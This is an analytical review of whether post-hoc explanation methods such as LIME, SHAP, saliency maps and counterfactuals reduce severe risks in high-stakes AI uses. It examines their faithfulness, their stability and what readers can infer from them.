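# Do post-hoc explanations reduce severe risks in high-risk uses of AI?

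## Post-hoc explanations and the ways they could reduce harm

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or of how the model behaves in general. A separate method or the model itself produces the explanation after training, without changing the model. A hospital might want to know which part of an X-ray raised a model's estimate of the chance that a patient has pneumonia, and a bank might want to know why its model gave an applicant a low score. Neither can usually find out by inspecting the model, because many of the most accurate models combine millions or billions of numbers in ways nobody can trace by hand. Such a model is usually called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret, and in that sense even a simple formula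 can be a black box.

The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one simple or constrained enough that people can follow its own computation. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice that consists entirely of three rules: it predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Rudin wants models of this kind to replace explained black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer them where feasible but note in *Position* that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version. That may be changing, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models built to be interpretable. According to that paper, standard training optimises only for prediction,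 so nothing ties the quantities in an explanation to the quantities that drive the output. A post-hoc method can still explain an ordinary model correctly, but there is no guarantee that it will.

The distinction between post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models is not always clear. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim of inherent interpretability must itself be verified. For example, researchers treated attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that govern how much each word draws on the others, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that a complete printout of a neural network's weights is a perfectly accurate account of its computation, but that nobody could understand it for any serious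 problem.

### What the main methods take in and give out

Many common methods are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works on any model that the user can run. LIME splits a single case, such as an email, into parts that a person would recognise (words for a text, patches of similar pixels for a photograph). It deletes parts at random to make several thousand variants, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The output is a short list of parts with positive or negative weights. The fit minimises the sum of two penalties, one for disagreeing with the model near the original case and one for complexity, so the explanation is a short approximation that holds only near that case.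 Some behaviour cannot be explained by a list of parts at all, such as a model labelling photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let *D* be the set of all *d* features, and let *v(J)* be the model's average output when the features in a set *J* keep this person's values while the remaining features vary as they do across the population. The attribution to feature *j* is then

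$$\phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\bigr]$$

The formula gives the change in the average output when feature *j* is fixed, averaged over every possible order of fixing the features one at a time. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features before *j* are exactly those in *J*.

In an invented loan model with two features, income and debt ratio, the average score across all applicants is 0.60. Fixing only income at one applicant's value lowers the average to 0.50, fixing only the debt ratio lowers it to 0.40, and fixing both lowers it to 0.20, the applicant's own score. The two features can be fixed in either order.

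| Order | Movement from income | Movement from debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt ratio | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| Debt ratio, then income | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average of the two | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The attributions, −0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt ratio, sum to −0.40, which is the fall from 0.60 to 0.20. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only one additive attribution has it together with two other properties: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger or equal effect. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice software estimates the attributions rather than computing them exactly.

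The usual feature attribution for images is a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of a class score (for "dog", say) with respect to every pixel, using one backward pass through the network, and plots its size. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network, at the last layer that still preserves the layout of the picture. This layer produces a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds the grids up and drops the negative values. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in some of the paper's networks) but specific to a class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog yields a different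 map for each animal. Both methods need access to the network's internals but no retraining.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, ideally close to the original, for which the model would decide differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got one on £45,000. The applicant learns something to act on without the lender disclosing anything about the model's internals. Finding a counterfactual requires the model, the case and some measure of distance between cases. There are usually many, and the nearest may be useless to an applicant who cannot change the feature it alters, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations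 Informative?*, define an anchor, which is roughly the reverse of a counterfactual, as a simple rule that covers the case, with a figure for how often the model gives the same decision to other cases under that rule.

Explanations based on pixels often don't match the concepts people use. An eye specialist grades diabetic damage to the retina by signs such as tiny aneurysms, and TCAV, presented in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), takes such concepts as its input. The user collects pictures that show a concept (30 sufficed in one test) and a set of random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they cause at some layer of the network, which gives a direction in the network's internal space that represents more of the concept. TCAV then calculates the fraction of pictures in a class that would get a higher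 class score after a small step in that direction. Because random pictures also produce a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard any concept whose score does not differ reliably from one half. On a retina model that often graded mild disease as moderate, TCAV traced the error to a sign that belongs to the moderate grade.

Another family of explanations traces predictions to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would change if the model had never seen a given training example. Retraining without each example in turn would be far too slow, so they approximate the result from the slope and curvature of the training loss. Given a model, its training data and one prediction, the method ranks the training examples by their estimated influence on that prediction.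 For a simple model of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. Newer approximations can be applied to large language models, but *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations did not verify that the top-ranked documents have the property at issue. A document may rank high because of another feature that tends to occur alongside that property.

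Finally, a language model can explain its answer in words, either afterwards or through a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. (A chain of thought still counts as post-hoc because the model produces it after training.) These explanations are the easiest kind to obtain and read, since they require only a request and come in ordinary prose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call them "highly plausible, questionably faithful". One reason they give is that the model writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer, with no separate access to how that process worked.

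### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing them is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

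Asking readers whether an explanation seems right measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. Language models widen the gap between plausibility and faithfulness because their training rewards coherent and agreeable text. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's reasons for a wrong answer persuasive.

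Faithfulness is also hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on proxies, such as deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. An explanation that is simpler than the model must also leave something out, so it can't be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. That seems the right standard for a safety measure too, though a bail decision requires a more faithful explanation than a film recommendation does.

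### Severe risks and four routes to less harm

A severe risk is a chance of grave or irreversible harm, such as death or the loss of liberty or livelihood, or of serious harm to many people. A use of a model is high-risk if a wrong or abused output can lead to such harm. Rudin lists cases from before 2018: wrongful refusals of parole, bail decisions that freed dangerous people, and pollution models that rated badly polluted air as safe. The risk depends on the decision that follows from the output, since the same kind of network may sort holiday photographs or look for tumours. Consumer credit is a borderline case. One refusal seldom ruins anyone, but a lender may apply a single model to many people, and for some of them the loan decides whether they keep a home or a business.

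A post-hoc explanation does not change the model's output, so it can reduce harm only if someone reads it and acts differently because of it. Four kinds of reader could do this.

Post-hoc explanations can help a developer find a defect before release. Developers usually look for shortcuts, which are signals that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to use one. It learned to tell wolves from huskies from 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and no husky. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect is large, but the defect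 was easy to spot, and because every student answered the same questions twice about the same ten pictures, a few might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations.

Their other experiment, which is closer to real work, used a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on its own test set but 57.3% on fresh websites about the same subjects, because it relied on accidents of the data such as the word "Posting" in message headers. A cleaned-up version scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better one when shown explanations from both.

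Professionals can use explanations later, to judge individual predictions. In an illustration from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who knows that the headache has another cause can discount the prediction. This reduces harm only if the doctor overrules the model when it is wrong and accepts its prediction when it is right. A persuasive explanation can worsen overreliance, which means following a model's wrong advice. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles and found that people given explanations did only slightly better on average than people given the AI's advice alone (7,706 participants in that comparison). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended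 to report larger gains.

Explanations could help people contest decisions that affect them. Wachter and colleagues list three things an explanation could do for such a person: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to challenge it, and show what they could change to get a better result next time. The last is called recourse, and it requires a change that is within the person's power. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have accepted them at £45,000. If the applicant actually earned £46,000, the first figure reveals a mistake; otherwise, the second gives them a target. The law already requires some decision-makers, including US lenders, to give reasons. But contesting a decision mostly repairs harm after the event, so it protects people least when the harm is irreversible, as when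 a hospital wrongly sends home a patient who then dies.

Auditors, who may be regulators, journalists or court experts, look for misconduct such as discrimination, often in organisations that do not want it found. TCAV gives a small example of how explanations might help. Kim and colleagues used it to find that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in widely used image networks, although the networks were not trained to recognise gender. Explanations can also lead to false accusations. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US parole and bail decisions. Because race carried weight in the linear model, ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a stand-in model can use race to imitate a score that never takes race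 as an input.

How good an explanation has to be seems to depend on who is reading it. Günther and colleagues think that an explanation that supports no sound conclusion may not be a big problem in debugging or exploring data, but is a problem in safety-critical or legal settings, where people expect to rely on it. Sheh and Monteath are stricter about debugging, and hold that anyone who corrects faults needs to know whether an explanation comes from the decision process itself or is a rationalisation by an outside observer. Günther and colleagues seem closer to right about debugging, because a developer can treat an explanation as a guess and test it, in the husky case by giving the model a picture of a wolf on grass. A refused applicant normally cannot rerun the lender's model, and an auditor may see only what the organisation chooses to supply.

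### The argument in five premises

The case for post-hoc explanation as a protection against severe risk then comes to this, for any particular method and use:

1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. It supports the inference that its reader needs.
3. The reader acts better because of it.
4. That action prevents harm.
5. The gain exceeds the costs and beats the alternatives.

Premises 1 and 2 concern feasibility, premises 3 and 4 concern adequacy, and premise 5 concerns trade-offs. Separating them matters because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes common definitions for the field, similarly argues that a method that yields information about a model can still need separate evaluation for fidelity and for benefit to the user.

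The loan model shows how premise 2 can fail while premise 1 holds. A second model could have the same average of 0.60 and the same score of 0.20 for the applicant, but an average of 0.45 when only income is fixed and 0.35 when only the debt ratio is. Its SHAP values would again be −0.15 and −0.25. Yet if the applicant's income were instead drawn at random from applicants' incomes, the expected score would rise by 0.20 under the original model and by 0.15 under the second. Both explanations are correct, but the applicant can't work out from either what a change in income would do. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model might behave that the prediction alone leaves open. Premise 2 requires at least this, but the explanation must also rule out the possibilities that the reader needs ruled out.

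The step from premise 2 to premise 3 depends on a person interpreting the explanation correctly. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions printed in them, so that they could check whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, and then showed saliency maps to 50 crowd workers. The workers correctly identified which one the network relied on more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment can't determine whether the maps were poor or the workers misread them, but the distinction would matter little to a hospital that had bought the maps as a safety measure.

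The number of patients who could benefit shrinks at each step between an accurate explanation and a better outcome. Suppose a hypothetical screening model misses cancer in 100 patients a year. Its heat map is accurate for 80 of them and contains a usable clue for 40 of those. The radiologist overrules the model for 20 of those 40, and earlier treatment changes the outcome for 10. The heat map has then helped 10 patients, despite being accurate for 80, before subtracting any patients harmed because a map led the radiologist to overrule a correct result. Saving ten lives could still be well worth the money, but premise 5 depends on what a second radiologist or a better model would have achieved for the same money.

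Premise 3 can hold without premise 1, because a false explanation could still improve decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the silly ones and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The highlights help only because they indicate whether the answer is correct, and a plain confidence score would give the same help without misleading anyone about the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that professionals weigh a language model's reasons as arguments on their merits, whatever the model actually computed, but they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". The two positions are consistent only if the professional can check the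 argument independently, as a doctor sometimes can. An auditor asking whether a lender's model uses race cannot rely on such a check, because the question is about the model's computation itself.

Researchers have studied the five premises unevenly. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, which bears on premise 1, and 11% included a user study, the minimum evidence needed for premise 3. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. About three quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful, though people with good experiences may have been more likely to reply. Of the same respondents, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter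 had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

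## Do explanations describe the model accurately and consistently?

Premise 1 requires an explanation to be true of the model. *Technical Barriers to the Adoption of Post-hoc Explanation Methods* (Lee, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) names two obstacles to using post-hoc methods: it is difficult to assess whether an explanation is faithful, and the methods lack robustness. The two problems overlap, because if two explanations give conflicting answers to the same question about the same model, at least one is false. But explanations that seem to conflict can both be true if they measure different things or describe different models.

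### How researchers test faithfulness

Deletion tests work on images as well as words. The tester covers the patch that the saliency map ranks highest, records how far the model's score falls, and moves on to the next patch. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. But an image with patches covered is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the model relied on the missing patch. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reduce this problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* by replacing each patch with a blurred copy.

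Another version, called Remove and Retrain, retrains the model without the top-ranked features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also produces a different model, which can switch to a remaining feature that carries the same information as a removed one. The removed feature will then look unimportant even if the original model used it heavily.

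Randomising the model's weights is a more basic test. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random numbers. The tester can compare the explanations from before and after the change without knowing the correct one. The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but a method that responds to the model may still describe it wrongly.

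Researchers can check an explanation against a known correct answer by planting a signal in the data. They build a task in which only one part of the input predicts the label, train a model until it is accurate, and check whether the explanation points to that part. The captions that Kim and colleagues printed on their training pictures served a similar purpose. These results are the easiest to interpret, but they may not hold outside the planted task, because a real shortcut in a hospital's images may be much fainter than a printed caption.

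### The 2018 sanity checks and the dispute about them

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used randomisation to test several popular saliency methods. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, until nothing learned was left. At each stage they made a new map for the same image and measured how similar it was to the original. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. A network can memorise such labels (theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the training data), but it does no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map for a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or random ones, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

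Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. The method computes a gradient much as the plain method does, but sets negative values to zero at each layer as it works back through the network, which makes the maps look more appealing. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues found these maps very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture without using any model.

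Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar when they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When they included this, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. So the map still looked like a reasonable explanation of a bird after it had lost its information about the model.

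Later work partly supported these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of eight methods, all those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to maps from a newer kind of image network and found low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, which is the desired result.

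Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue instead that a method may fail the check because of the choice of task. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to the digit simply because there is nothing else to respond to. The maps for a trained and a random network can then look alike without any fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where the correct map would differ between the two networks. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a chosen group of classes, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random network, so it passed the check and its maps were correct. The evidence is largely example maps judged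 by eye, a habit Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but in these tasks the viewer at least knows the right answer.

Binder and colleagues criticise the scoring. The check rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, so a method that outputs random noise gets an excellent score because its two maps are unrelated. Plain gradients are noisy and benefit from this. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower layers intact, so if those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after. In some networks, connections that skip layers carry so much of the signal past a randomised layer that the output changes little, and a faithful explanation should then change little too. When Binder and colleagues compared the methods by deletion, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients,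 which reverses the 2018 ranking.

The dispute has narrowed but not ended. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still holds that maps insensitive to a model's weights would not help debug it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) in effect argues that failing the check on one task does not show that a method is insensitive in general. These positions are compatible, and Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle that an explanation must depend on the model. But pure noise can pass the check, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. Yona and Greenfeld suggest comparing methods on purpose-built tasks. For a hospital, that would mean planting a signal similar to the fault it fears and checking whether the map highlights it.

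### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all thought the numerical scores were not comparable between methods.

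Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *A* and *B* have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Suppose one explanation of a refused loan lists income, debt and age as its top three features, and another lists debt, income and savings. They share two of the three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, so here it is zero. The strictest measure also requires those features to have the same sign.

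They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model, usually by sampling) and four gradient-based methods. The results varied greatly with the kind of data.

| Data | What Krishna and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 features | For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants |
| News sentences, top 11 words | Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods |
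| Photographs, outlined regions | LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, single pixels | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Disagreement was also stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS. Fewer and larger features seem to reduce disagreement, although the two photograph comparisons differed in their methods as well as their features.

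Explanation methods can disagree even when each describes the model correctly. For example, a linear credit model's score might rise by two points for each standard unit of income and fall by one point for each standard unit of debt. For an applicant with exactly average income and unusually high debt, the gradient ranks income first because the score is most sensitive to it. SHAP ranks debt first and gives income a value of zero, because an average income does not move this applicant's score away from the population's average. Something similar probably explains part of the disagreement on COMPAS. Sampling error in SHAP was not the cause, because with only seven features Krishna and colleagues could compute the SHAP values exactly from all 128 subsets.

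Users who don't know what each method measures still have to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory, reputation for stability or publication date. Another third concerned whether the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two proposed measuring fidelity to the model. The sample is small, but the participants know the tools well, and a doctor or loan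 officer is unlikely to do better.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This could spare users from having to choose between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement should not count as evidence that explanations are faithful until a separate test confirms it. The approach also changes the model, so it is not purely post-hoc.

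### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

Even a single method that computes its attributions exactly can rank features differently after someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature *j* in model *f*, for instance the average size of its SHAP value across many cases. They define three properties that one might want from a ranking of features:

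- It is faithful if it puts *j* above *k* whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes that training can produce a model *f* in which feature *j* matters more than a collinear feature *k*, and another model *f′* in which *k* matters more than *j*. Suppose that some ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two features first, say *j*. Because it is stable, it must also put *j* first for *f′*. But to be faithful to *f′* it must put *k* first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts *k* first instead, the same contradiction arises for *f*. Caraker and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

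The theorem's importance depends on whether such pairs of models exist in practice. Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that they do. Suppose two features play interchangeable roles in the data, and a model relies more on the first. Swapping the two inputs gives another model that is exactly as accurate but relies more on the second. Which of the two a developer gets depends on chance in training. Gradient boosting, for example, builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If the trees use one of two correlated features first, they capture most of the signal the features share, so later trees gain less from using the other. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula which predicts that, at a correlation of 0.9, the trees should use the favoured feature about 5.3 times as often as the other. Their simulations gave ratios between 1.3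 and 2.5, so the formula exaggerates the imbalance, but the theorem doesn't depend on the formula.

In a standard dataset of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 models, the order of their importance flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. High correlation alone did not make the order unstable. Average area and the average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and their order flipped only 2% of the time. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, because one feature in each correlated pair mattered much more than the other.

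To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. A dataset counted as unstable if three or more models reversed the order given by the rest for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

Most of these datasets come from a benchmarking suite, and Caraker and colleagues note that companies may prepare their data to contain fewer correlated features. They consider 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair with a true reversal rate of 10%. But chance can also inflate the figure. They calculate that a pair that truly reverses in 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and one pair crossing it is enough for the whole dataset to count as unstable. With 30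 such independent pairs, at least one would cross about 90% of the time. This may partly explain why datasets with many features did so badly. The survey is good evidence that reversals are common, but not that they usually affect the features people care about most.

Caraker and colleagues stress that they are not criticising SHAP, which can be correct for every one of these models. Each model's ranking is fixed, so the instability appears only when someone retrains the model or compares several versions of it, as lenders, hospitals and auditors routinely do. A radiologist who asks why the installed model flagged a patient can still get a true answer. But a researcher who concludes from one model that tumour perimeter predicts cancer better than tumour area may be reporting an effect of the random seed. A lender's stated reason for refusing a loan can also change with the seed.

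### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. The developer trains at least 25 models with different seeds, computes SHAP values for each, and averages the importance of every feature. Two averages will almost never be exactly equal, so two features count as tied if their averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. In simulations, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which correlated features swapped ranks from 16–19% to 3–4%.

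Some pairs need many more models. Let Δ be the true gap between the average importance of two features, and σ the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between them. To keep the chance of getting the order wrong to about 5%, the number of models *M* must satisfy

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The developer needs 11 models if the gap is half the standard deviation, and 271 if it is a tenth. The order of breast tumour perimeter and area still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report that the rate fell to zero with 50, but that is probably an artefact, because they trained only 50 models and so had only one possible set of 50 to average. Their formula gives about 120 models for this pair.

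Averaging also changes what the explanation describes. An average over 25 models shows what the training procedure tends to learn, but a hospital may use a single model that differs from the average. Caraker and colleagues recommend that people debugging a deployed model report that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability. This seems right for severe risks, because the deployed model is the one that can hurt someone.

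### What developers can do in practice

The easiest improvement is to calculate explanations exactly, where possible, instead of estimating them. For models built from decision trees, software can compute exact SHAP values from the paths through the trees, which removes sampling noise. Neural networks usually require sampling. Caraker and colleagues explained one small network 20 times, each time comparing it with a different random sample of 50 background cases, and found that 11% of feature pairs were unstable. With 200 background cases, this fell to 4%. When they instead retrained the network 20 times, 87% of pairs were unstable, so a larger background sample reduces only the smaller source of instability.

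LIME's explanations can also vary between runs on the same model and case, because it fits its formula to randomly chosen variants. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, argue that an explanation without a measure of confidence may mislead. Two earlier methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, already attach a range of credible values to each attribution. Chugh and colleagues' method, EAGLE, also chooses its variants more carefully. After a first batch, it picks variants that are close to the original case and about which the fitted formula is most uncertain, runs the model on them, and refits the formula. In their experiments on tables and images, this made EAGLE's explanations more repeatable than those of several competing methods.

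A narrow range indicates that another run would produce much the same fitted formula, but a straight-line formula can still poorly describe a model that curves sharply near the case. Chugh and colleagues' mathematical guarantees assume that the model's responses are linear plus noise. An explanation can also be perfectly repeatable yet unrelated to the model, like an edge detector's output, so developers need to test faithfulness as well as stability.

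Testing whether explanations stay stable when a small model is retrained takes little compute. Caraker and colleagues suggest looking for groups of correlated features, training five models, and moving to 25 or more if any two features in a group are too close in importance to rank reliably. With 500 features and 20 models, their full procedure took under two and a half minutes on a single processor core. They also offer a quicker check that needs only one model made of decision trees and is based on how often the trees use each feature. On the breast tumour data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs, so a lack of flagged pairs is weak evidence of stability. Fixing the random seed makes the ranking reproducible, but new data can still reverse it. When they kept the seed fixed and trained 50 models on different subsets of the data, 45 pairs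 were unstable.

If the instability remains, the developer can disclose it. Caraker and colleagues suggest naming the correlated features, giving an estimate of how often their order flips, and describing them as "interchangeable contributors". The developer can still report the importance of the group as a whole, which is usually much more stable than the order within it.

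## What can be inferred from an explanation

Premise 2, that an explanation supports the inference its reader needs, failed for the two-feature loan model although the SHAP values were correct. A single feature is enough to cause the same problem. Suppose a lender has trained one of these two models, which predict the risk of default from income alone:

| Income | Share of applicants | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
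|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 40% | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| £30,000 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| £40,000 | 40% | 0.03 | 0.82 |

Both models have an average output of 0.50, and both give 0.80 to an applicant who earns £30,000. Income is the only feature, so SHAP attributes the whole +0.30 gap to it in both cases. A raise to £40,000 would cut the applicant's predicted risk to 0.03 under model A but leave it at 0.82 under model B. The attribution compares the applicant with the average, so it doesn't show what would happen if their income changed, which is what the applicant wants to know. Most people would guess that earning more helps, and they would usually be right, but they would be relying on what they know about lending, not on the explanation.

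### Why attributions can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the same problem arises with any number of features. Their theorem covers attributions with two properties. An attribution is complete if its values sum to the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output over some reference population:

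$$\sum_{j}\phi_j(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, for any model of the form $g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_d(x_d)$, it gives feature *j* the attribution that feature would get if $g_j$ were the whole model. SHAP has both properties. Integrated Gradients does too, because the gradients along its path add up to the total change in output. Its reference population is the single input where the path begins.

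Now suppose the user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near *x*, such as whether the output rises when income rises slightly. The user needs some rule for turning attributions into an answer. Call the rule's sensitivity its lowest chance of correctly answering yes, over all the models for which yes is right, and its specificity the lowest chance of correctly answering no. The theorem states that for every such rule

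$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which sum to 1. No way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

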